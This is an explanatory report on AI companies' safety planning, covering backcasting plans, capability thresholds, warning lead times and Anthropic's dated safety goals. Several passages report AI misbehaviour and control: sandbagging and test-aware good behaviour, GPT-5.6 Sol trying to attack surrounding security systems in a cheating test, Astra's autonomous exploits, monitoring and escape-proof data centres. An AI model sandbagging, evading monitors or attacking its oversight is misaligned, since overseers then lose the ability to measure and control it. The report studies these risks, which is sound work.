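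Bowman expects AI systems about as capable as human researchers to do much of that work. To rely on them, the company must know before the second stage begins how to get useful research out of models that may be slightly misaligned. It also needs monitoring that would prevent serious harm even if a model were trying to cause it. From these requirements, Bowman derives tasks for the first stage, such as finding ways for people to supervise complicated work and building deliberately misaligned models to test the monitoring. OpenAI's 2023 Superalignment plan also relied on AI to do the alignment research, but it set a deadline, while Bowman ties each task to a level of capability.

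Bowman applies the same reasoning to lead times. Anthropic uses a scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), on which more dangerous models need stricter protections. He wants tests for ASL-4 models to be ready when models reach ASL-3, and tests for ASL-5 models when they reach ASL-4, because a good test takes many attempts to develop.

### The closing part of Anthropic's roadmap

Anthropic's official plan covers a much shorter period. In the closing part of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company describes the protections it expects to have as AI advances. It thinks it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its systems could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large teams of top researchers. The fields it has in mind include energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself. By then, Anthropic expects to have achieved most of its roadmap goals, including:

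- ambitious security projects, such as a mock-up of an extremely secure research environment and a way to check that outputs really come from the intended model
- first-class internal testing of its safeguards, and automated investigation of attacks
- a published plan that policymakers could use to make the whole industry safe
- close monitoring of all its internal AI development
- regular alignment audits and other measures to keep Claude to its constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants it to behave

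Anthropic has since completed some of these goals. It has retired its original goal on Claude's constitution, though the constitution is still on the list.

Not all of the goals' dates fit the forecast. Anthropic has set a target of 1 July 2027 for a broad effort to protect its internal systems against theft and tampering, but it thinks AI could be automating research several months before that, in early 2027. Working strictly backwards from the forecast would have meant choosing an earlier date or explaining how Anthropic would manage without the improvements until July.

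Isolated computer networks are a similar case. Bowman expects models in his second stage to need protection from the most capable state-backed attackers, which will probably include running them on computers with no connection to outside networks. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It is much better for a company to learn early that a necessary step will take longer than the time available, because it then has to speed up the step, find a substitute or slow down.

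### What the two plans lack

The table compares the two plans with the main elements of a backcast.

| Element | *The Checklist* | Closing part of Anthropic's roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Desired end state | Legitimate institutions make the most important decisions | No description |
| Alternative routes | Preparation for a pause, and limited release of risky models | None |
| Constraints | Anthropic stays near the frontier and remains a viable business | Policy should not slow democracies relative to autocracies |
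| Outside participants | None in the planning, but outside bodies should judge safety cases | None in the planning, but outsiders can read most of it |
| Test of whether the steps are enough | Safety cases for particular models | None for automated research |

Both plans work back mainly from a feared outcome. Robinson accepted this as a form of backcasting, since a planner can start from a bad future and ask how to avoid it. It also suits a company that finds it easier to forecast what its models will be able to do than to say what the world should look like afterwards. But Anthropic's list doesn't cover what should happen next if the company completes every goal and AI then begins to automate research safely. Bowman at least says who should decide. He hopes a company still making major decisions in his third stage would help hand them over to institutions with democratic legitimacy, some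 of which may not exist yet.

Bowman calls staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority of the first stage, subject to demanding safety requirements, because a company without access to the best models can do little of the safety work he describes. His plan therefore excludes most futures in which Anthropic slows down for a long time while competitors continue. A fuller backcast would include at least one such future and compare the results.

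The more serious problem is that Anthropic does not show that the listed goals would be enough to support the strong safety argument it recommends once models can automate research. They would all help, but like the Dutch target for meat, they could fall well short of their aim.

In Anthropic's defence, the roadmap is mainly a management tool. The company says it publishes the goals as a "forcing function", meaning that a public promise makes it easier to get many departments to work together. Most of the roadmap is ordinary planning by Kishita and colleagues' definition, since Anthropic can carry it out without changing how the AI industry works. But Anthropic's long-run target is an industry whose risks stay low, which would require changes far beyond one company.

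### A plan for the whole world

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a backcast that tells a year-by-year story about how governments could make the arrival of superintelligence go well. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, but the group presents *AI 2040* as a recommendation. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Co-author Thomas Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

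Alexander (2026), in *Introducing Plan A*, explains the reasoning behind the story, to which he contributed. In the story, people have AI systems by about 2040 that they have very good reason to trust. These systems have the final say over things like nuclear weapons, so that nobody can use them in a coup, while human governments still decide ordinary policy.

To build such systems, people first need a great deal of alignment research. Under the plan, AI does most of this research during a long pause that begins in the mid-2030s, when models are about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Since these models may not be fully aligned, they work in heavily guarded data centres that they could not escape even if they tried. The United States and China will only pause if each can be sure the other is not cheating, so both must know where almost all advanced AI chips are and be able to inspect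 the data centres that use them.

Some of the equipment for these inspections does not exist yet, and Alexander estimates that it would take one to two years to prepare. The team had wanted the two countries in its story to agree to a pause early on, but realised while writing that they would have no reliable way to verify it. So it went back and added an urgent programme to develop verification technology. A high-level list of recommendations could easily have left this out.

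The plan's delay also has a time limit. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. The START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia lasted a few decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that if China secretly kept the other 1.5%, China would need more than a decade to develop AI that gave it a decisive advantage. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would keep improving until small groups could train dangerous models on ordinary research computers. Alexander concludes that the two countries should get what they want from the agreement within a decade or two.

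*AI 2040* therefore has an end state, constraints and a rough test of whether its steps would work, which Anthropic's list lacks. But nobody who wrote it can carry it out. Alexander says that in the story America makes only good choices, while other countries behave realistically and try to cheat when they would benefit. This makes the plan a useful test of whether an agreement could survive cheating by other countries, but it provides little evidence about whether an American government would propose one.

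Plan A seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will see AI as a race to superintelligence and make it central to their relations with China. A reader who commented on the announcement doubted this and thought politicians were more likely to treat AI and China as separate issues. The reader was also surprised that the government never takes over the AI companies in the plan. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team welcomes scenarios with different assumptions, including plans that are less desirable but easier to carry out. The team also remains very uncertain about its estimates for secret projects.

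### Control and changing goals

One objection to backcasting is that it assumes someone can control events and that people will still want the same future decades later. But AI developers cannot control their competitors or governments, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their stated targets within a few years.

Supporters of backcasting reply that this misunderstands its purpose. Robinson meant his scenarios to show how feasible different futures were and what each would involve, so that people could choose between them. He did not mean them as blueprints. Quist agrees that nobody can change a complex system by orders alone, but thinks that a shared vision can influence what many people do, and expects them to revise it along the way. Since 2010, researchers have combined backcasting with adaptive methods, which allow a plan to change as evidence comes in.

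The AI Futures Project soon reconsidered part of its plan. *AI 2040* puts international agreement before serious regulation at home, but the team's later *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be better to start with American rules and extend them to other countries. One of its proposals is that companies should use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. Both plans aim to slow AI development before superintelligence.

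This reply works well for a study that explores what is possible, but it creates a problem for a company. If Anthropic can change both its steps and its target, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it has learned something or lowered its standards. Anthropic says it will try not to make its roadmap goals less ambitious just because it cannot achieve them. The Natural Step's approach would go further by keeping a company's principles fixed, so that outsiders could still judge its overall progress even if everything else changed.

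The reply is weaker on control, because a shared vision can only influence people who share it, and Anthropic's competitors and the governments it depends on had no part in writing its roadmap. Backcasting can at least show where a plan depends on someone else. When Bowman worked out who would judge safety cases, for example, he concluded that the world urgently needs outside organisations trusted across the political spectrum to do this. He also concluded that Anthropic can do very little to create them, because they must be independent of the companies they judge.

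## Capability thresholds that call for stronger safeguards

Most safety frameworks tie protections to what a model can do rather than to a date. To work back from a date, a company needs to forecast when models will become dangerous, and forecasters' estimates differ by years. Holden Karnofsky described the general rule in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must have certain protections in place and must delay the model until they are ready. People can agree on this rule even if they disagree about when, or whether, the ability will arrive.

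### How companies build an if-then rule

A company first names the harm it wants to prevent. OpenAI sets thresholds only for severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. There must also be a plausible way for AI to cause the harm, and testers must be able to measure the ability involved. People must not have been able to cause the harm with the tools of about 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons meet all these conditions. OpenAI is still studying nuclear weapons and has set no threshold for them.

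The company then looks for the ability that would make the harm possible. Google DeepMind traces the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and identifies the smallest set of abilities the model would need. For known biological weapons, the crucial ability is giving expert help to non-experts.

Next, the company defines how much of that ability calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives meaningful help to a novice, meaning anyone with basic relevant training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI compares this help with what the novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The fixed year serves the same purpose as the 2023 baseline in Anthropic's threshold for new weapons.

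Testing for dangerous capabilities is difficult because developers can't let novices try to build a weapon and count how many succeed. Testers instead use substitutes, such as difficult questions about laboratory work or trials in which people attempt harmless procedures with and without a model. They also have to get the best performance they can out of the model, because a determined attacker would. Researchers call this practice elicitation. Google DeepMind, for example, gives its models extra tools and computing time during tests. METR found that seven companies' policies cover elicitation, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

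Companies also need a warning level below the threshold, because a test at the threshold would come too late. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" that a model should reach if it might become dangerous before its next full assessment. In 2025, Anthropic's checkpoint for automated AI research was a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model could not complete them, Anthropic considered it safe to assume that the model could not automate research. Once a model could complete them, the company would start testing for the threshold itself and aim to have stronger security ready or nearly ready.

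Finally, the company says which safeguards it needs and when. For a model at the High threshold in biology, OpenAI requires strong protection against theft during development and protection against misuse before release. The company also has to be willing to wait if the safeguards are late. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic originally committed to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. METR found that eight companies' policies include conditions for halting development.

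### The current thresholds

The table compares the latest numbered versions of the three oldest frameworks: Anthropic's version 3.4, OpenAI's version 2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.1. OpenAI sets two levels in each area. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI: High | OpenAI: Critical | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training. New weapons: replaces the rare specialists a well-funded team would need | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process without people | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
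| Cyberattack | No threshold | Automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or invents and carries out new attacks from a general goal | Helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Automated AI research | Replaces all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the rate of AI progress | Equals a strong mid-career engineer as assistant to every OpenAI researcher | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Acceleration: has made AI progress much faster than in the past. Automation: can do the work of any Google team improving AI, at similar cost |

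Anthropic made the most changes in 2026. It had never set a threshold for cyberattacks, but until February it promised to keep assessing its models' ability to carry them out. In May, it rewrote its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The April version covered models that significantly helped, for example, moderately funded teams with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The May version requires only damage comparable to that of COVID-19, but the model must replace the world-leading specialists rather than just help the team, so it is hard to say whether the threshold became stricter overall.

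Google DeepMind added a lower tier in April, called Tracked Capability Levels. In biology, the lower level covers attacks that could do significant but not severe harm. Another level in this tier covers models that understand their own situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. OpenAI has not changed the wording of its thresholds since April 2025, although it promised a broader framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

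Similar thresholds can lead to very different protections. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. At the threshold for new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security that should stop most attacks by leading state hackers, which is roughly level 4. Google DeepMind recommends level 2 with some additions for its biological threshold, because it doubts that the people who would gain most from the model could steal it. It recommends the same for cyberattack, although it expects well-resourced states might want such a model. It argues that automated defences could limit the damage and that tighter security would slow innovation too much.

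Companies also require safeguards at different stages. Once a model reaches a Critical threshold, OpenAI requires them during development, even if it does not plan to release the model. Google DeepMind requires its protections against misuse only before release. For automated AI research, the company also requires protections before high-risk internal use, but not for further development. The Hugging Face breach happened during testing, so a company that focuses on release could miss a similar accident.

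### How Anthropic defines automated AI research

Automated AI research has proved especially hard to define. Anthropic first set a threshold for it in October 2024, then split that threshold in two in March 2025. The first was for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the second was for a more advanced model that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic's 2026 policy has a single threshold, which the company judged it had reached in the autumn.

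Under Anthropic's July version, either of two conditions is enough:

1. Anthropic's models could fully replace all its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
2. AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that probably relate to the automation of AI research.

The second condition has two parts. First, Anthropic must see, or expect to see, overall AI capabilities advance twice as fast as it would expect if AI contributed little to AI research, and twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen without such contributions over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than something like extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration if it continues.

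Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic gives an example in which computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms also become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain in effective computing power. Two such years multiply it by 9 × 9, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. In general, if a normal year multiplies effective computing power by *g*, a year at double the rate multiplies it by *g*².

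Doubling the pace of progress is a much higher bar than doubling the productivity of researchers. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so one who writes code twice as fast may spend the time saved waiting for a free computer. Anthropic warns that doubling what goes into research does not necessarily double progress.

Anthropic revised the definition in April 2026 to make it "better reflect our underlying intent", and described most of that month's changes as clarifications. The April version compared the rate of progress only with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The awkward result was that AI could count as having doubled the rate even when progress was no faster than before. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chip shortage would have slowed progress from ninefold a year to threefold without AI, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. At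 threefold a year, ninefold progress would take two years instead of one, so AI would have doubled the rate.

In July, Anthropic decided that such a case should not count. It argued that if other factors kept slowing progress, they might continue to cancel out the help from AI, so there would be no particular reason to expect acceleration. The threshold is meant to identify the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which better AI makes still better AI ever more quickly, so Anthropic added the comparison with the fastest past progress. It also required that further acceleration seem likely, rather than merely possible, as in the April version.

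The July definition fits that purpose better but is harder to meet. A company could rely on AI for most of its research and still not meet the second condition, as long as overall progress stayed steady. The first condition might still apply, and Anthropic has a separate threshold for models with opportunities for serious sabotage. But the 2025 thresholds and the checkpoint below them would have given earlier warning. Anthropic accepts that it may make sense to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with less demanding safeguards.

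OpenAI sets a higher bar for speed. Its Critical threshold requires a generation of progress in one fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI's example is going from o1 to o3, two of its earlier reasoning models, in only four weeks. A company whose rate of progress had tripled because of AI could have crossed Anthropic's threshold but still be well short of OpenAI's, unless its models had also become better than human research scientists.

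### When a company cannot rule out danger

Tests often leave a company unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required the company to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it could not, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. All its earlier models had needed only the second level of protection, ASL-2. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic training build a biological weapon, but the model had enough additional knowledge of such weapons compared with its predecessors that Anthropic could no longer rule this out. The ASL-3 protections included new weapons filters and limits on how quickly data could leave the computers where the model's weights were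 stored. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4, and it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed what its ASL-3 security had to withstand. It excluded insiders working for a state and sophisticated insiders, such as technically skilled employees with unusual access. Anthropic explained that it was mainly concerned about large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that this was more likely to result from a way around the filters than from theft. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before it needed to meet the standard.

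OpenAI reached a similar decision about cyberattacks fifteen months later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI moved tests into isolated environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and monitored it wherever it could take actions. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements.

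OpenAI continued testing, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had crossed the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Outside experts or staff with specialist knowledge led some of the assessments, in which Astra took over a computer through a well-protected web browser after the browser opened a malicious page. It also combined several operating system flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

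OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. A critic had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet specified them. OpenAI therefore had to work out much of what the safeguards should be while it was developing the model. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August but continued some smaller-scale work under stricter controls. On 1 September, 25 days after its first warning, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release.

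A precautionary rule costs money even when the danger turns out not to be real. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored, and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. But leaving a dangerous model unprotected could do far greater harm that can't be reversed, so it makes sense for a company to act before it is sure the danger is real.

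### How early the warning must come

If a company needs nine months to build a safeguard, the warning has to come at least nine months before its models reach the dangerous level of ability. More generally, if the safeguard takes *L* months and ability doubles every *D* months, ability grows by a factor of 2^(*L*/*D*) while the company builds the safeguard. The warning level must therefore be no higher than the dangerous level divided by that factor.

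METR reported in November 2026 that the length of the mostly software-related tasks AI could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. It measures length by how long a skilled person would take, and counts a model as able to complete tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. With a doubling every 3.6 months, task length grows about 5.7-fold in nine months, so the dangerous level must be about 5.7 times the warning level to leave nine months between them. At METR's March 2025 estimate of a doubling every seven months, about 2.4 times would be enough.

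As an illustration, if models became dangerous once they could do tasks that take a person 100 hours, the warning would have to come when they could do tasks of about 18 hours at the faster growth rate, or 41 hours at the slower one. Nobody has shown that the ability to help with a weapon grows at the same rate as the ability to write software, or that either is dangerous at 100 hours.

| Time to build the safeguard | Gap needed if ability doubles every 7 months | Gap needed if ability doubles every 3.6 months |
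|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |
| 20 months | 7.2 times | 47 times |

The last row uses the time between Anthropic's first policy and the launch of its weapons filters. A 47-fold gap would be almost useless as a warning, because a company would have to issue the warning for models that were far from dangerous. With lead times that long, the company has to start building safeguards before it sees any sign of danger.

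The time between tests makes the problem worse, because a model could pass the warning level the day after a test. If the company tests every six months and needs nine months to build the safeguard, it must allow for 15 months of progress. At the faster rate, the gap then rises from 5.7 times to about 18 times. In October 2024, Anthropic extended one of its testing intervals from three months to six, because frequent testing left its teams too little time to test thoroughly or improve their methods. Better tests may well have justified the longer interval, but the company would also have needed a larger gap.

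Anthropic's 2023 policy did include a gap, a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with the efficiency of algorithms. That is close to 5.7, but the two figures aren't comparable, because a model trained with six times the effective compute cannot necessarily do tasks six times as long. At the ninefold yearly growth in Anthropic's example, a sixfold buffer would last about ten months. If AI started to speed up its own development and the pace of progress doubled, to 81-fold a year, the same buffer would last only about five months.

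Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, when it switched to informal estimates of how much models would improve. It said the science of testing was not mature enough to predict the right buffer size with confidence. Google DeepMind's framework still promises a buffer but doesn't give its size. If progress speeds up, Google DeepMind may test more often or adjust its alert thresholds. It may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the dangerous level. Moving the threshold is sensible if the original was too cautious, but without a figure or a published reason for each change, outsiders could not tell whether the company was correcting the threshold or ignoring a valid warning.

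A company can also prepare safeguards faster by building on earlier ones. OpenAI had been strengthening its protections against cyberattacks since February 2026, when it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity capability. It could therefore adapt existing filters and monitoring for Astra.

### Where thresholds fail

Much of the wording is vague. Anthropic uses the phrase "significantly help", OpenAI refers to "meaningful" assistance, and Google DeepMind refers to harm at "severe scale". Two careful testers could disagree about whether the same result qualifies. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while Google DeepMind's framework is less precise. The standard for judging safeguards is also unclear. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber protections, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared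 with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI does not say what rate would have been too low.

Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest treatment, but it acknowledges that its assessments still often involve some subjective judgement. Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and hopes to become more specific over time. It gave up its fixed tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks or raise alarms far too early. But a company that interprets its own vague threshold has an obvious incentive to interpret it in its own favour, so who judges the evidence matters more when the wording is loose.

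Tests also become less informative as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how much more the model can do, and a model may have seen the flaws and their solutions in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version with 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code on web pages. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws. The new version was much more informative than the original, but it took time to build and may soon become outdated too.

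Some dangers are easier to measure without a test. Google DeepMind may assess automated AI research by how much its own work has sped up, since it does not expect anyone else to try harder to automate that research. A model can hardly hide its ability by answering questions badly if the company is measuring its own progress. But this evidence arrives late. OpenAI calls faster progress a "lagging indicator" of self-improvement, and Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold covers only models that have already made AI development much faster. Anthropic's threshold allows for this delay, because the company can act on acceleration that it expects.

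Trials with people, such as the large biology trial that Anthropic supported, have a similar weakness. If a trial takes nine months and ability doubles every 3.6 months, the newest models could be more than five times as capable when the results arrive. Evidence that an old model was safe is then of little use in judging its successors, although evidence that it was dangerous remains useful. OpenAI addresses this by running quick automated tests on every important release and occasionally checking them against slower, more thorough studies. This can work as long as the relationship between the two kinds of result holds for new models, which a company cannot check until the next slow study.

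A model that recognises a test could deliberately perform badly if the test measures dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only because it suspects that someone is watching. OpenAI plans to use testing methods that overcome sandbagging or, failing that, to assume that the model's real ability is at the upper end of what the evidence allows. That is the right precaution, but the assumption works only if testers know roughly how much ability a model could be hiding.

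The problem also affects tests of behaviour. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks in a simulated environment and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of these tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI took this as evidence of better alignment, but Astra would have produced the same result if it had recognised that the opportunity to cheat was a test. OpenAI kept monitoring the model after release in case its training had not worked as well as the tests suggested.

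## Milestones with dates and what became of them

Anthropic has set twelve dated safety goals since February 2026, counting separately two security projects that it lists under one heading. By early December it had met six and retired one, and five were still open. OpenAI has also set dates, but for what its models will be able to do.

### Why publish goals that are not binding

Anthropic describes its goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets, so it can miss one and continue training and releasing models. The targets are mainly meant to get departments with different priorities to work together. A weapons filter, for instance, needs researchers to build it, engineers to run it and support staff to help customers it blocks by mistake. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that such work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial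 priorities". Once a target date is public, a manager who wants to delay the work has to explain why Anthropic should publicly miss it.

Anthropic believes that its earlier policy had this effect on its weapons filters. But that policy carried a heavier penalty, since the company had promised to hold back models until the protections were ready. It is unclear whether fear of embarrassment works as well. The blogger thezvi calls the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. However, a company that must stop training whenever it misses a goal will probably set easy goals or count doubtful results as successes.

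Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staffing or funding for its roadmap goals. A company can promise to fund research even though it can't promise that the research will succeed. OpenAI made a loosely worded promise of this kind when it pledged computing power to its Superalignment team.

Anthropic also hopes that other developers will publish their own goals, and wants policymakers and customers to know where safety practices are heading. The public version leaves out some details that could help attackers or competitors. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the full version.

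### The seven goals that Anthropic has closed

Anthropic's *Previous goals* archive keeps the original wording of each goal alongside the result. Dates in the table are in 2026 unless another year is given.

| Goal | Set | Due | Stated confidence | Test of success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start ambitious security projects | 19 February | 1 April | High | Begin one to three projects, with further goals and timelines | Met; logged on 2 April |
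| Report on data retention | 19 February | 1 April | High | Finish an internal report, then set a new goal within six weeks or announce that there will be none | Met on 29 March; no new goal |
| Roadmap for policymakers | 19 February | 1 July | None stated | Develop and share ambitious policy proposals | Met in June; two new policy goals in October |
| Mock secure research environment, phase 1 | 2 April | 15 May, moved to 30 September | None stated | List the components needed and make a first estimate of costs and timelines | "Broadly achieved" |
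| Proof of which model produced an output | 2 April | 30 September | None stated | Build a prototype | Met |
| Automated red-teaming | 19 February | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Find more substantial weaknesses, in total, than outsiders in a reward programme | Met on 6 October |
| Upholding Claude's constitution | 19 February | 1 October | Moderate for most parts, high for some | Keep the constitution current, check training data against it, and assess models' alignment | Partly done; retired on 19 October |

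The goals due on 1 April required Anthropic only to start some projects and write a report, so it had good reason to be confident about them. The report dealt with customers whose data Anthropic agrees not to keep. Such agreements protect sensitive information but make misuse harder to detect. On 5 May, within its six-week limit, the company decided not to set a new goal. It had begun a major project on data retention for certain future models, and thought that other internal processes would put enough pressure on staff without a public date. The decision makes sense if the roadmap is a management tool, but it leaves outsiders with no deadline for an important piece of safety work.

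The policy proposals appeared in June as the Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), which calls on governments to make developers test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, bring in external evaluators and disclose results and incidents. It also calls on them to invest in defences that would make biological attacks and cyberattacks harder to carry out.

#### A deadline moved by four and a half months

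The mock research environment is a small-scale trial of how Anthropic's staff would work under extreme security, including isolated networks. Ten days before phase 1 of the trial was due, the company moved the deadline from 15 May to 30 September so that the people involved could work on broader security improvements, which it expected to do more for safety. This may well have been the right choice, but Anthropic kept the target date for those improvements at 1 July 2027, so outsiders could not see whether moving staff had sped them up.

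In October, Anthropic judged that it had achieved the substance of the first phase. It had listed the controls it would need, built prototype environments to measure how much those controls would slow people down, and begun using some of the controls. It had not concentrated on matching physical security, which was part of the original idea.

The other security project addresses the risk that an attacker secretly alters or replaces a model after training. Anthropic's prototype checks that outputs come from a particular set of weights. While developing it, the company began digitally signing all model output that travels between its internal systems, which has already exposed one rare and harmless fault.

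#### A research goal met early

Anthropic met its automated red-teaming goal almost three months early. Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses. Between 20 April and 11 September, the company offered outsiders rewards for finding ways around its filters against biological weapons. It made 24 comparisons between their results and those of an automated system, covering eight questions on each of three generations of filters. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 comparisons and equalled it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the reward programmes took weeks or months.

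This result is impressive and useful, since a company that can test a filter in two days can also repair it sooner. But the goal also covered filters against chemical weapons, and Anthropic reported no comparison for those. The company had also hoped the method would help it stay ahead of state-backed attackers, who would have far more resources than people competing for rewards. Beating those competitors is therefore only a first step.

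#### The alignment goal

Anthropic met only part of its alignment goal. It kept its public constitution up to date and measured how well its models followed it. All its recent system cards include evidence from interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. It also tested its alignment arguments on deliberately misaligned models, though less extensively than it had intended. It checked a representative sample of training data against the constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped the routine checks.

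In July, Anthropic had already loosened one part, a promise to update the public constitution within 90 days of changing the internal one. Under the new wording, which Anthropic called a clarification, the 90 days begin only when the company deploys a model trained on the changed version. That could be months after the change.

On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" while it considered which goals would be most effective for alignment. "Partly missed" would have been a more accurate label than "retired". Version 3.4 of the policy requires risk reports to cover changes to the roadmap and any failure to meet a goal, so Anthropic should have to explain the decision in a risk report.

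Since then, alignment has had no dated goal of its own, unlike the roadmap's other three areas (security, safeguards and policy). Anthropic still promises to keep the public constitution current, and one of its open goals covers monitoring AI systems inside the company. But it has set no date for a new alignment goal, whereas it gave itself only six weeks to decide on a follow-up for data retention.

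### The five goals still open

| Goal | Set | Due | What Anthropic wants to have by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on embedded evaluators | October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | A published proposal on how governments can support outside evaluators who work inside AI companies |
| Automated attack investigations | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | A system that investigates misuse with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some products |
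| "Eyes on everything" | February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Central records of all critical AI development work, with AI searching them for threats |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | October 2026 | 15 January 2027 | Published proposals, or an explanation of why there are none |
| Security improvements across the company | February 2026 | 1 July 2027 | A "strong majority" of a list of improvements |

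Anthropic appears to have published neither policy document by 5 December, ten days before the first was due. It has done work related to both. On 30 November, Amodei outlined possible legislation that would require embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and control the pace of development at the frontier. He called it an early outline, so more detailed proposals may follow.

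Anthropic has also started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's, and the team will publish its risk assessments, according to the company's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up embedded evaluation. There are still no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic's December proposal is supposed to address funding, access and independence. Funding is probably the hardest of these, because an evaluator that depends on a company for its income has a reason to judge it leniently.

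The two goals due on 1 January are harder for outsiders to track. Anthropic's full title for the monitoring goal begins with "Moving toward", so almost any progress would meet it. Anthropic is more definite in its policy, where it lists achieving this level of monitoring among its plans for models that can automate AI research.

In October, Anthropic also widened the security goal to include the physical security of data centres and the security of the computing platforms it runs directly, but kept the July 2027 deadline. As written, the goal is more ambitious than it was in February.

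### What outsiders can check

Only the three policy goals have a test that anyone can apply, which is whether Anthropic publishes the document. Even then, readers must judge whether the proposals are ambitious. The goal on the pace of development is particularly hard to fail, since an explanation for having no proposals would also meet it.

Outsiders can check parts of some other goals. They can read the public constitution and the system cards, but not the training data. They could see that Anthropic announced its data retention decision on time, but could not judge the quality of the report. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a research article on tracing outputs to particular weights, so other researchers can study the technique without being able to inspect the prototype.

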